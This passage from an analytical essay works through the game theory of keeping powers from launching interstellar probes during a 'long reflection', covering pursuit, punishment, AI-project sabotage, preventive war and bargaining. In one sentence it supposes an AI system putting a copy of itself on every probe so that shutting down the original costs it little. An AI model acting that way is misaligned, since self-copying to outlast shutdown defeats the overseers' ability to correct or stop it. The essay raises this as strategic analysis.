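| None | 99% | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

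*Time needed to launch at every reachable galaxy, using the whole output of a finished swarm*

The last row relies on the expansion of the universe to slow the probes, which would work only for the most distant galaxies. The 500-ton replicator comes from a cautious 1980 design, and the gap between the two right-hand columns shows how much depends on making the machine small. The paper describes its assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency as its weakest. A speck of dust can destroy a probe at these speeds, so the paper's plan sends 40 probes to each galaxy in the antimatter case. If dangerous dust were ten times denser than assumed, the paper's formula would require about 700 trillion probes for each of the farthest galaxies. Dust inside the Milky Way might also force a power to launch from staging points thousands of light-years away.

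A defector could launch before its swarm was finished. Launch time is inversely proportional to the energy available, so a power with 1% of the full swarm's output could complete the fusion launch in 25 days. Sending one fusion probe to one galaxy would take roughly as much energy as the world now uses in three years. A swarm built to power cities could look much like one built to power coilguns, so although the other powers would have decades of warning that somebody was building a swarm, they might have only hours of warning that its owner meant to launch.

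### Chasing a probe

Suppose a probe leaves at 90% of light speed, and the other powers need ten years to build a faster one. Their pursuer sets out at 99% of light speed when the probe is nine light-years ahead, and closes the gap by 0.09 light-years each year. It catches up 100 years later, 99 light-years from home. If the probe were heading for the nearest star, just over four light-years away, it would have arrived before the pursuer left. To get there first, the pursuer would have to leave within about five months of the launch.

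Speed matters more than the length of the head start. If the probe travels at 99% of light speed and the pursuer at 99.9%, the chase takes 1,100 years with the same ten-year head start. If both travel at the same speed, the pursuer never catches up. Reaching 99% of light speed takes almost five times as much energy per kilogram as reaching 90%. When the pursuer catches up, it has to find a small, dark object and hit it while passing at more than 80% of light speed as measured from the probe. A defector could make this harder by launching a thousand decoys.

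A slow probe might still be caught. Jordan Stone, who studies the governance of space, argues in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* that later missions could overtake one launched in the next couple of decades. If a probe travelling at 10% of light speed had a 50-year start, a pursuer at half the speed of light would catch it in 12.5 years, about six light-years out. A premature launch might therefore be reversible if it happened early enough, but the technology that makes settlement easy would also make pursuit very hard.

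Armstrong and Sandberg add that the expansion of the universe would let some fugitives escape for good. Fugitives who headed for its edge fast enough might be out of reach before their pursuers discovered which way they had gone. The surest way to stop them is to cover most of the universe with "police probes" first. A long reflection could hardly do this, because sending out the probes would itself be the irreversible expansion that the powers had agreed to postpone.

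### When patience stops helping

An out-of-reach prize raises W, the defector's payoff after the others notice, from P to P + e, where e is the income per period that it draws from beyond their reach. The payoff T during the L undetected periods stays the same, so restraint requires

R ≥ (1−δ^L)T + δ^L(P+e).

For very patient powers, this condition approaches R ≥ P + e. If R is 3 and P is 1, restraint is possible only if e is below 2, however quickly the others notice a launch.

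| Out-of-reach income per period (e) | Lowest δ if others notice after 1 period | Lowest δ if others notice after 10 periods |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.933 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.960 |
| 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.978 |
| 1.9 | 0.952 | 0.995 |
| 2 or more | none | none |

*Patience needed for restraint, with T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1*

The table assumes that the extra income starts as soon as the others notice the launch, but probes take time to arrive and settlements take time to grow. If the income starts D periods after the launch, with D at least as long as L, restraint requires

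R ≥ (1−δ^L)T + δ^L·P + δ^D·e.

Suppose e is 3, the others notice after one year, and the income starts after 100 years. A power with a δ of 0.99 holds back because it gives too little weight to income a century away. A power with a δ of 0.999 launches. In this example, restraint works only when δ is between 0.5 and about 0.996, so a power can be too patient as well as too impatient. An organisation run by AI systems with fixed goals might be so patient that it is the most reliable partner in a trade agreement but the least reliable in an agreement about launches to other stars.

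However, e is large only for a power that values distant outcomes for their own sake, such as the survival of its descendants or the spread of its beliefs. A settlement 100 light-years away could send back knowledge, but any message would take a century to arrive, and almost no goods would be worth shipping. For a ruler who mainly wants wealth and security at home, e may be close to zero, and ordinary punishment could be enough to deter them.

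### What the others can still hold hostage

The other powers can make restraint more attractive by lowering P. They could seize a defector's assets, cut off its trade, exclude it from later decisions or, at the extreme, attack it. If this reduced the defector's payoff at home from 1 to −5, a very patient power would hold back as long as e was no more than 8. The other powers could also deny a defector any part of the regions its probes had not yet reached, although they would have to start launching too.

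Retaliation would not bring the probes back, however, and by then the punishers would have little to gain from carrying it out. The threat would be more credible if it served another purpose, such as preventing a second launch. Harsh punishment would also fall on millions of people who had no part in the decision.

Existing law helps somewhat in deciding whom to punish. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (Haqq-Misra, 2023) explains that the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes governments responsible for authorising and supervising their companies' activities in space. Governments also keep jurisdiction over the objects they launch and are liable for damage those objects cause. A state could not easily disown a company that launched from its territory, and if the company came from another country, both governments could be answerable. The treaty has 110 parties, including every state that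 can reach space.

These rules would be weaker beyond the solar system. Haqq-Misra doubts that governments could continuously supervise long missions, especially if private agencies had technology that few states possessed. The treaty forbids countries to claim territory in space, but a settlement that nobody could dislodge wouldn't need legal title to keep its territory. Liability for damage would hardly apply to a probe that settled an empty star system and harmed nobody.

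Some actors would have little at home for anyone to threaten. Armstrong and Sandberg expect that, as energy becomes more plentiful, small groups will eventually be able to launch on their own. They mention utilitarians who want to fill the universe with value, space enthusiasts, some religious groups, and criminals and oppressed people trying to get away. People who leave on a ship take most of what they value with them. An AI system that put a copy of itself on every probe would lose little if someone shut down the original. A government about to lose a war might launch because it expected to lose everything anyway.

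### Whether anyone could take back a settled galaxy

If other powers could later conquer what a defector had settled, they could still reduce e. The researcher Beren Millidge argued in November 2025 that such a conquest would probably be impossible. He imagined a war between two equally advanced civilisations, one in the Milky Way and one in Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years away. Each could use the energy of its whole galaxy, within the known laws of physics.

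Lasers would strike without warning, because nothing travels faster than light. But an attacker in Andromeda would see its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. The attacker could still hit stars and planets, which follow predictable paths, but would almost certainly miss small habitats that changed course at random. A projectile moving close to light speed could steer towards such habitats, but the light from its launch would arrive first, giving about 280,000 years' warning at 90% of light speed and about 25,000 years' at 99%. The defenders would only need to push it slightly off course. An invasion fleet would have to slow down in full view, then fight a civilisation with all its industry nearby. Millidge concluded that a prepared defender could make conquest not worthwhile, though a surprise attack might cripple an unprepared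 one.

Millidge's account of lasers seriously underestimates how much their beams spread. A beam spreads by an angle of about 1.22λ/D, where λ is its wavelength and D the width of the emitter. Millidge expected emitters thousands of kilometres wide to hit targets a few hundred kilometres across. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (2026) calculates that an infrared beam from an emitter 10,000 kilometres wide in Andromeda would be about three million kilometres across when it reached the Milky Way, more than 200 times the width of the Earth. Narrowing it to 300 kilometres would take an emitter, or a linked array of them, about 100 million kilometres wide. An anonymous critique, *SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS*, gives a figure more than a hundred times larger, which the formula does not support at the same wavelength. Shorter wavelengths would shrink the emitter in proportion. Weaker lasers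 make conquest harder, so this correction strengthens Millidge's conclusion.

*SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS* also disputes Millidge's claim that deflecting projectiles would take little energy, estimating that pushing a million-ton projectile aside at short notice would take about 10²⁰ joules. At 90% of light speed, however, the projectile would carry more than a million times as much energy, so the defender would still have a huge advantage. The critique also argues that a black hole would not shield anyone hiding behind it, because its gravity focuses light. The critique's most important point for a long reflection is that Millidge assumes the two sides are equal, when a power that launched a century before its rivals might be far stronger than any of them by the time they met.

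Defence also has a much smaller advantage over short distances, as Millidge accepted. At ten light-years, the same planet-sized emitter could focus its beam on a spot about 12 kilometres wide, and Earth's position ten years ahead is easy to predict. A projectile launched from that distance at 99% of light speed would give only about five weeks' warning. People who stayed on Earth to deliberate could therefore be vulnerable to a hostile settlement around a nearby star, even if whole galaxies were impossible to conquer.

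Strong defence weakens one of the two main motives for defecting and strengthens the other. Powers that would launch out of fear that a rival's settlements will later overwhelm them have less reason to, since they will keep any galaxy they hold. But a power that wants as much as possible can be confident of keeping whatever it reaches first, and each year it waits, it risks permanently losing places that others settle. Strong defence therefore probably makes restraint easier among powers that already want to wait, and harder with any power that values a large share of the universe more than a share in a joint decision.

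### Dangers that leave nobody to retaliate

Some acts would leave no one to punish the offender. Stone calls these galactic existential risks, events that could destroy the long-term potential of a spacefaring civilisation of any size. One is vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which space drops into a more stable state. The change would destroy all matter in its path, and nobody would see it coming because it would spread at the speed of light. Other examples are self-replicating machines designed to exterminate life, and strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter on contact.

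Stone argues that spreading out makes these dangers worse. A settlement on Mars protects humanity against an asteroid that hits the Earth, but it also adds one more group that might start vacuum decay. If 100 million independent star systems each had a one-in-a-trillion chance per year of triggering it, the combined risk would be one in 10,000 a year, and the chance of survival would fall below half after about 6,900 years. This is the weakest-link problem with 100 million participants instead of five. Punishment would be useless even against someone who feared death, because no one would be left to carry it out. Stone thinks the most likely culprit would be someone trying to end suffering across the galaxy, who might not fear death at all.

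Nobody knows whether these dangers are real. Stone's best guesses are a 50% chance that vacuum decay could happen and a 20% chance for strange matter. He is certain that hostile self-replicating machines are possible, but puts the chance that they could end a galactic civilisation at 75%. His overall confidence that any such risk is both real and powerful enough has since varied between 20% and 70%. He once expected attack to win in space but now expects defence to win, which makes the machines less of a threat but does not reduce the risk from vacuum decay.

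The calculation also assumes that the star systems act independently. Armstrong and Sandberg describe settlements that are at most two launches removed from their founders, which might make it easier to keep the same goals everywhere. If every system ran the same reliable AI, the number of systems would matter much less, though a fault in the AI could affect all of them.

Stone concludes that, before the first interstellar settlement, people need a system of governance that can prevent such acts, and that a long reflection would give them time to design it. If he is right, a defector that launched without any control over its future colonies would be creating the actors most likely to destroy those colonies, which would lower the value of e. Even ambitious powers would then have a reason to wait, if they believe the danger is real.

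### Stopping the act beforehand

Denial has to work before the launch or other action that the powers want to prevent. The most detailed recent proposal for denial concerns AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state racing for sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Rivals would have reason to do so whether they feared that the project would succeed or that its creators would lose control of it.

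The sabotage would escalate in stages. A state would first spy on its rival's AI projects. If one looked close to giving the rival a decisive lead, the state could secretly interfere with training, then openly attack the data centres' power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments explain this ladder in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a general war. It also recommends building data centres away from cities and using inspections to reassure rivals. The name, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, recalls mutual assured destruction, but the threat is mostly one of denial, because the attack is meant to stop the project rather than punish its owner.

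Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation criticised the analogy with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear powers deter one another from using weapons they already have, whereas this strategy requires a state to attack a rival for developing a technology. Such an attack could start a war, and it might fail if the rival had spread its computing over many protected sites. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that governments may misjudge how close a rival is to a breakthrough, and so miss a real one or bomb a harmless project.

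Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that states already spy on one another's AI companies, that a project big enough to matter would be hard to hide, and that deterrence can work without perfectly clear red lines. Their case depends partly on the weakness of the alternatives. This is a fair argument about the next few years, when a treaty may be out of reach, but it applies less to a period of centuries.

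Sabotage mostly delays a project, so a state would have to keep succeeding to hold it back. Suppose each successful attack sets a project back by one year and has a 90% chance of working. The chance of holding the project back for ten years would be only about 35%. A 90% chance of holding it back for 1,000 years would require each attack to work 99.99% of the time. Better algorithms could make sabotage harder by reducing the computing power a project needs, which would make the project easier to conceal.

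The same approach might suit interstellar launches better. A Dyson swarm would be very large, take years to build and be hard to hide during construction, whereas an AI project could move to other data centres. Sabotage would still be dangerous if the swarm also supplied electricity to billions of people, because bombing it would harm all of them. Its owner could also use the collectors to attack anyone who came near. Sabotage would therefore be safest early on, while the swarm was small and few people depended on it, but the owner's intentions would also be hardest to prove then.

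Another option is to let probes leave but send an enforcer with each one. Because it is hard to punish anyone millions of light-years away, Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (August 2026) proposes that every departing probe carry a superintelligent AI with overwhelming power in the colony the probe founds. The AI would stop the colony from seizing other people's territory, threatening the universe or causing suffering on a vast scale, and it would let further probes leave only if they carried a copy of itself. Otherwise, colonists could govern themselves. The paper acknowledges that this would lock in a code that might be badly written, and that a bug shared by every copy could be catastrophic. Using different designs would reduce that risk but increase the chance that one of them was flawed. The AI would also need to watch every large factory, and its authors would probably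 oppose the idea without strong guarantees that the AI would enforce nothing beyond the narrow code. The paper suggests delaying launches until people have had time to settle the rules, but a single power that launched without the enforcer during that delay could defeat the proposal.

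## Shifts in power and promises that cannot be kept

A power willing to wait for a joint decision might still abandon restraint if it expected to be much weaker by the time the decision came. The others could promise it a fair share now and break the promise later. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A bargain that would benefit all sides fails because one side will later have the power and the motive to break it.

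### Why states fight when a bargain would cost less

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) begins with a puzzle. War is costly, so there should always be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting, yet states still go to war. Suppose two equally strong states dispute a prize worth 1, and a war would cost each of them 0.2. Each expects only 0.3 from fighting, so both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than 0.3.

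Private information explains some of these wars. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought his forces had a fifty-fifty chance of winning if they attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russians because they would have had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining the plan of attack might have ruined it.

A commitment problem can cause war even when neither side has any secrets. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and there is no sheriff to stop them. Expecting to meet again does not deter them, because the victim would be dead and unable to retaliate.

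*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) traces several kinds of war to large, rapid shifts in power. A state may lose power because its rival's economy is growing faster, because negotiating gives the rival a chance to strike first, or because it gives up a strategic hill that would strengthen the rival in the next negotiation. In each case, the side that is about to become weaker has a reason to fight while its chances are still good. The argument also covers coups and any other act that uses up resources to secure a permanent share of something, as an interstellar launch would.

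### When a decline makes war worthwhile

Suppose a declining power and a rising one contest a prize that yields 1 in every period. The declining power would win a war with probability p now and p′ from the next period onwards. The winner keeps the prize for good, but the war costs the declining power c in every period, whoever wins. Fighting now is worth (p−c)/(1−δ) to the declining power, where δ is the discount factor.

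If it does not fight, the most that the rising power can give it today is the whole prize, worth 1. From the next period, the rising power sets the terms and concedes only enough to prevent a war, which is p′−c per period. Peace is then worth at most 1 + δ(p′−c)/(1−δ), and the declining power does better by fighting when

p − δp′ > (1−δ)(1+c).

This is Fearon's condition with the one-off cost of war spread over all later periods. If p is 0.5, c is 0.2 and δ is 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.12, and the declining power fights if p′ is below about 0.42. A fall of about eight percentage points is therefore enough to cause war, and at a δ of 0.99, a fall of 0.7 points is enough. Patience (a higher δ) makes war more likely here because the rising power can compensate its rival in only one period, while the loss of bargaining power lasts forever.

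The model assumes that both sides know the odds, that a war settles the matter permanently, and, most importantly, that the rising power cannot commit to being generous later. It also assumes that the rising power keeps everything saved by avoiding war. In Powell's version, the declining power makes the offers and keeps those savings. If war destroys a fraction d of the prize and both sides are very patient, the declining power fights only if its chance of winning falls by more than d/(1−d), which is 25 percentage points for a war that destroys a fifth of the prize. Real bargaining probably falls somewhere between the two versions.

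| Rival's gain in strength in one year | Declining power's odds afterwards | Lowest δ that leads to war if the rival sets later terms | Lowest δ if the declining power sets them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49.5% | 0.993 | no war |
| 10% | 47.6% | 0.967 | no war |
| 100% (doubles) | 33.3% | 0.81 | no war |
| 300% (quadruples) | 20% | 0.70 | 0.94 |

*Effect of a single year's shift between two equal powers, if each one's chance of winning equals its share of their combined strength and war costs 0.2 (third column) or destroys a fifth of the prize (last column)*

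A declining power may go to war without expecting to be attacked. Fearon notes that Iraq would not have invaded the United States even if it had conquered Saudi Arabia after Kuwait. In his account, the United States fought over Kuwait to stop Iraq from gaining enough control of the oil market to dictate terms. During a long reflection, a power might similarly fear the terms on which the reflection would end.

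### The evidence on preventive war

Historians have often found this motive, which the political scientist Jack Levy sums up as "better now than later". A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, even claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In 1914, German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wished to promise not to endanger Austria-Hungary by pushing too hard in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced that promise once Russia was stronger. However, the Germans also seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. Fearon concludes that fear of decline made them more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself.

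Statistical tests of the theory are difficult because it concerns how much power leaders expect a rival to gain, while historical data mostly record the power the rival actually had. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* estimates those expectations and finds support for the theory. This is better evidence than cases that historians chose because war broke out, but it depends on how well the estimates match what leaders believed.

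Many declining powers have not attacked. Between 1990 and 2021, China's economy grew from about 6% to about three-quarters of the size of America's at market exchange rates. If strength had followed output, America's share of the two countries' combined strength would have fallen by more than one percentage point a year. In the simple model, that would have been enough to make a United States with a δ of 0.99 go to war. The United States may have been less patient, or may have expected to keep much of what was saved by avoiding war. Nuclear weapons also matter because they can make c at least as large as p, and then fighting is never worthwhile. A launch to other stars would avoid the losses of war unless the other powers responded by attacking, so nuclear deterrence might prevent preventive wars without preventing preventive launches.

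The simple model also assumes that the shift in power happens on its own. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts come from a state's own decision to build up its military. If rivals can see that decision perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the buildup and peace holds. If they cannot, a state may be tempted to arm in secret and present the result as a fait accompli, and its rivals may attack without conclusive evidence that it is arming.

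Suppose a power expects a payoff of 40, which a rival's secret programme would cut to 10, and a strike certain to destroy any such programme would reduce its payoff by 5. Striking is worthwhile if the chance that the programme exists is above one in six. A power that struck whenever the chance was just over that figure would attack a rival with no programme about five times out of six. A smaller loss from striking would lower the threshold and increase the share of mistaken strikes. Debs and Monteiro illustrate their theory with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, when Iraq had no active nuclear weapons programme.

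### How permitted activities can undo a restraint

A restraint agreement would forbid a few irreversible actions and permit almost everything else, including economic growth, AI research and space industry. Any of these could shift power quickly enough to undo the agreement even if nobody broke its terms.

Ordinary differences in growth might be enough to cause war among very patient powers. In the table, a power with a δ of about 0.993 would go to war over a 2% gap in one year's growth. That is also roughly the patience needed, in the earlier example with a temptation of 5, to deter a breach that could stay hidden for a century. The powers best able to sustain restraint by threatening retaliation may therefore be the ones most alarmed by a small decline. This holds only if the rising power sets the later terms, so guaranteeing every power a say in how the reflection ends would help.

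Industry in space could have a larger effect. A power that built solar collectors for peaceful purposes might come to control far more energy than its rivals while respecting a ban on interstellar launches. Suppose the future is worth 100 if two powers settle it together after the reflection, and a race would leave each with 35. If the growing power will later be able to secure 60 by acting alone, it can credibly promise the other up to 40, and the other waits. If it will be able to secure 70, it can credibly promise at most 30, so the other launches now to get 35, even though a 60–40 split would be better for both than a race.

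Compensation is also harder here than in the simple model. A rising power can hand over its oil revenue each year, but it cannot transfer the benefits of the distant future this way, because nobody receives any of them until the reflection ends. It could offer money, technology or territory instead, which might satisfy a government that cares mostly about life at home but not one that cares mostly about what happens beyond Earth.

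Power can also shift within a state. In Powell's model, a faction may start a war that its country would rather avoid. Suppose the faction in office gets 80% of what the country has and the faction out of office gets 20%. The government has an even chance of losing office in peacetime but is certain to stay if it wins a war. With even odds of victory and a war that destroys a fifth of the prize, the country as a whole would accept 40% of the prize to avoid war, but the government would demand 64%. The rival state would concede no more than 60%, so the two states fight. A government facing defeat at an election could have a similar reason to order a launch, if the launch would secure its place in the future.

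In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's model, patient rivals may fight even when the balance of power is steady, because one war could end the lasting cost of arming. Cheap inspections would help prevent war as well as cheating by making it less expensive for rivals to guard against each other.

### How large a shift AI could bring

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a country racing for superintelligence could lose the race, start a war, or lose control of the AI it built. War becomes more likely partly because an intelligence explosion could quickly give one state a decisive advantage. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would speed up more than tenfold within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. At ten times the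 speed, a one-year lead would be worth about ten years of ordinary progress.

Nobody knows how much military power such a lead would give. Some analysts think advanced AI could neutralise a rival's nuclear deterrent by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by building an impenetrable missile defence. Fearon himself disagrees, arguing in a 2025 essay cited by Rendall and colleagues that states could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Sceptics also point out that good ideas still have to go through procurement and production, and that spies might soon erase a lead. Negele, Juijn and colleagues report similar disagreement in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (2025) about whether AGI would change existing power structures, although they think it could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040.

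The danger of war depends on what leaders believe, and on how sure they have to be before they act. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so governments may disagree about who is ahead, and even unjustified fears of a first strike could make them quick to use force in a crisis. A theoretical result in *Preventive War and Sovereign Debt* (2022) adds to the concern, because it identifies less probable but more extreme power shifts as the most dangerous kind. An intelligence explosion fits that description, at least for people who think it unlikely. (The study's evidence from major powers between 1816 and 1992 bears on a different result, that higher interest on government debt makes war more likely.)

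The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues are less certain, because policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not eliminate a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and clear signs of an intelligence explosion could produce a similar crisis or lead a government to sabotage its rival's project.

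Disbelief in superintelligence is a weak safeguard because it would disappear just as the technology began to work. It may already be weakening, given President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But Rendall and colleagues find little public sign that China is racing for superintelligence, and worry that American talk of a race could persuade it to start. Rhetoric might then contribute as much as technology to the expected shift in power.

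### What could make the promises credible

Slowing the shift is the most direct remedy, because in the simple model war depends on how far a power's odds fall in one period. With a δ of 0.9 and one-year periods, a fall from 50% to 30% in one year causes war, but the same fall spread evenly over three years does not. At a δ of 0.99, the powers would have to spread it over 29 years. A limit on the pace of AI research could therefore preserve peace without stopping the research, but patient powers would need a much tighter limit than impatient ones. Every contender would have to accept it, since a limit on the leader alone would create a new rising power. Inspectors would also have to measure progress, which Rendall and colleagues expect to become harder as better algorithms let developers do more with ordinary hardware.

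Sharing the new technology can prevent war even when the shift in power is fast. Fearon notes that a rising state can have reason to give away some of its strength to avoid an attack, and he interprets the "compensation" of classical European diplomacy this way. States that gained territory were expected to let others make matching gains. If a power's strength doubled in a year, it could prevent war at a δ of 0.9 by transferring about 27% of its gain to the other power, or about 48% at a δ of 0.99. The rising power would lose less by sharing technology than by giving up territory, because it would keep everything it had. At a δ of 0.9, sharing enough to make the other power 46% stronger would also prevent war.

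The recipient would need proof that the shared AI was as good as the owner's and contained no hidden loyalties, and the owner would have to keep sharing each improvement. The powers could agree to share most easily before they knew who would be ahead. Sharing also spreads the ability to take irreversible actions, which makes the weakest-link problem worse. Safety research is easier to share, and Rendall and colleagues recommend doing so because no state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence. The United States similarly told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety research would reduce accidents but do little about the balance of power.

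A third party could guarantee the rising power's promises if it was strong enough to punish a breach after the shift and could be trusted not to exploit its position. One state that met both conditions for centuries would be close to a hegemon. A coalition might provide the guarantee instead. Among five equal powers, one that pulled ahead would be weaker than the other four combined until it was four times as strong as each of them. If its strength relative to each of them doubled every year, the guarantee would last only two years. The coalition would also have to stay united while the rising power offered its members separate deals.

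A rising power could also limit itself by design. It might build only defensive forces, give foreign inspectors a permanent place in its laboratories, or use AI systems that would refuse an order to break the agreement. Its promise would be credible only if the other powers could check these limits and respond before it finished removing them. The limits would also have to bind any later government, including one that took power in a coup, and expire when the reflection ended.

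Smaller gestures may help when the declining power is unsure whether the rising one is hostile. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that adopts limited containment short of war, which gives a hostile rival less to gain from pretending to cooperate. This makes cooperation better evidence of good intentions and can avert preventive war even when the shift in power is large. But the model implies that war remains rational if the two sides' goals are known to be incompatible. Two powers that want to settle the same galaxies, for instance, could not reassure each other this way.

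The powers could instead give up the means to defect, by dismantling large launchers and ensuring that nobody could build them quickly. Shifts in economic strength would then matter less, because a richer power could not immediately turn its wealth into settlements. But giving up such equipment can itself shift power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders believed that Stalin would use them to press for more. This led to a war that Fearon thinks both sides wanted to avoid. Small steps can avoid this problem. Powell shows that bargaining over a source of power need not fail when each concession changes the chance of winning a war only slightly. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, only a jump of 25 percentage points or more is sure to cause a war between very patient states.

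Two powers with ten launch sites each could close them one at a time, with both sides inspecting each closure before the next. They would still know how to build new ones. If one power needed five years to rebuild and inspectors noticed within the first year, the other would have at least four years to respond. Economic growth would shorten the rebuilding time, so the powers would have to keep recalculating the response time and add further limits on heavy industry in space if it became too short.

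## Abundance as a reason for restraint without force

Powers would need fewer threats and inspectors if none of them gained much by moving first. Some writers think advanced AI could bring this about by making every power so rich that a modest share of the future would satisfy it.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, illustrated the idea in a 2018 London talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, with two parties dividing a stock of resources. Suppose each starts with 0.5 units. If the total grows by 50% and one party takes 90% of it, the other falls to 0.15 units. If the total grows a thousandfold and one party takes 90%, the other still ends up with 100 units, which is 200 times what it had. Drexler calls the outcomes in which everyone gains enormously "Paretotopia".

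He measures value by the logarithm of resources, so every tenfold increase adds the same value. On that scale, having 90% of a thousandfold total is only slightly better than having half of it, and a party that tries for 90% risks a conflict in which it could lose far more than it would gain. He concludes that each party does best by aiming for a division that the others will consider reasonably fair.

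With logarithmic value, however, the size of the total matters only if a fight might prevent the growth. If a failed grab leaves a party with what it holds today, the grab beats an equal split when its chance of success is above 41% for growth of half, and above 92% for thousandfold growth. If a failed grab instead leaves the party with a tenth of the larger total, the chance of success must be above 73% for either amount of growth. So two powers that expect the same growth whoever wins have as much reason to fight over a thousandfold gain as over a small one.

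### How much a power wants more

Suppose a power that holds 1 unit today can choose between a guaranteed 20% of 10 billion units and a 20% chance of all of it, keeping its 1 unit if it loses. If value is the base-10 logarithm of what it holds, the guaranteed share is worth 9.3, while the gamble is worth 10 one time in five and 0 otherwise, an average of 2. If value is linear, so that twice as much is always twice as good, both options are worth about 2 billion.

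| How the power values resources | Guaranteed 20% | 20% chance of everything | Chance of winning above which racing is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearly up to 1 billion units, and nothing beyond | 1 billion | 0.2 billion | none |
| Logarithm (base 10) | 9.3 | 2 | 93% |
| Square root | 44,700 | 20,000 | 45% |
| Linear | 2 billion | 2 billion | 20% |
| Square | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 4% |

*A power with 1 unit choosing between a share of 10 billion units and a race for all of them*

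The case for restraint through abundance therefore depends on how much powers value additional resources as they gain more. A power with logarithmic value would settle for a guaranteed 100 units, a hundred-millionth of the total. A power with linear value would settle for 20% only because racing brings losses, such as those from war or the waste in Hanson's race between colonists, and it would reason the same way if the total were ten units.

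A power with logarithmic value still does slightly better by taking everything if it is certain its launch would succeed, scoring 10 instead of 9.3. But a 7% risk of ending up with only its original unit is enough to deter it, while a power with linear value would accept a risk of up to 80%. Inspectors who stopped one launch in ten could deter the power with logarithmic value but would do little to deter the one with linear value.

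### What people want once they are rich

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse accept part of this reasoning in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). Most people's selfish wants are fairly easy to satisfy, so as people become very rich they should spend more on whichever other wants are hardest to satisfy. These may be altruistic, but someone might also want twice as many blissful copies of themselves, galaxies as collector's items, or ever more shrines to their own image. Today's billionaires offer little reason to hope that wealth makes people altruistic. They own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return.

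This is a serious problem for the argument, because abundance satisfies the wants that make a power cautious. A larger prize can therefore make a power more willing to gamble. Suppose a power values its own comfort logarithmically (this time with natural logarithms) and also gains 1 point for every billion units it spends on an ideological project. If the prize is 10 billion units, a guaranteed 20% is better than racing unless the power's chance of winning is above 73%. If the prize is 10 trillion, that threshold falls to about 20%. In either case the power spends only the first billion units on comfort and puts the rest into the project, which has no limit.

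Few people now have linear wants on a cosmic scale. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that wealth and reflection with the help of superintelligent advisers could each make such wants more common. A long reflection might therefore end with powers less willing to share than they were at the start.

### Trade between value systems

Powers with unlimited wants can still share if they want different things. Ord's *Moral Trade* describes exchanges after which both sides believe that the world is better or that their moral duties are better met. Someone who cares about recycling might stop littering in return for a neighbour's promise to recycle. Brian Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) argued that rivals with different values may do better on average by compromising than by fighting for everything.

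The gains from compromise could be enormous in space. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine one group that wants a pleasant, recognisable society and another that wants as much happiness as possible, wherever it is. The first could have the Milky Way and the second every other galaxy within reach. If about four billion galaxies are reachable, as Armstrong and Sandberg estimate for the fastest probes, the second group would give up one galaxy in four billion. Some groups could even share the same resources. One that valued only bliss and one that valued mainly wisdom might agree to create people who had both.

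Trade helps much less when both sides have linear wants and they have different, exact ideas of the best use of a star. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of two people who agree that worship matters most but worship different gods. Each would gain more from trading with an environmentalist than with the other. Two powers with rival versions of the same ideology might have little to offer each other.

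Bargaining also lets people make threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can threaten to mistreat them unless he gives her what she wants. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that spending even a small share of resources on carrying out such threats could destroy much of the future's value, at least on moral views that weigh bad things more heavily than good ones. A power that expected such threats might want to launch early so that it could settle out of the others' reach.

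### A bargain struck before anyone has won

Powers with logarithmic value could choose the guaranteed 20% only if someone guaranteed it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes that the United States and China agree in advance that whoever reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both could gain from such an agreement while neither knows who will win, a position philosophers call a veil of ignorance. Drexler's later *Framework for a Hypercapable World* similarly treats uncertainty as a pressure towards cooperation.

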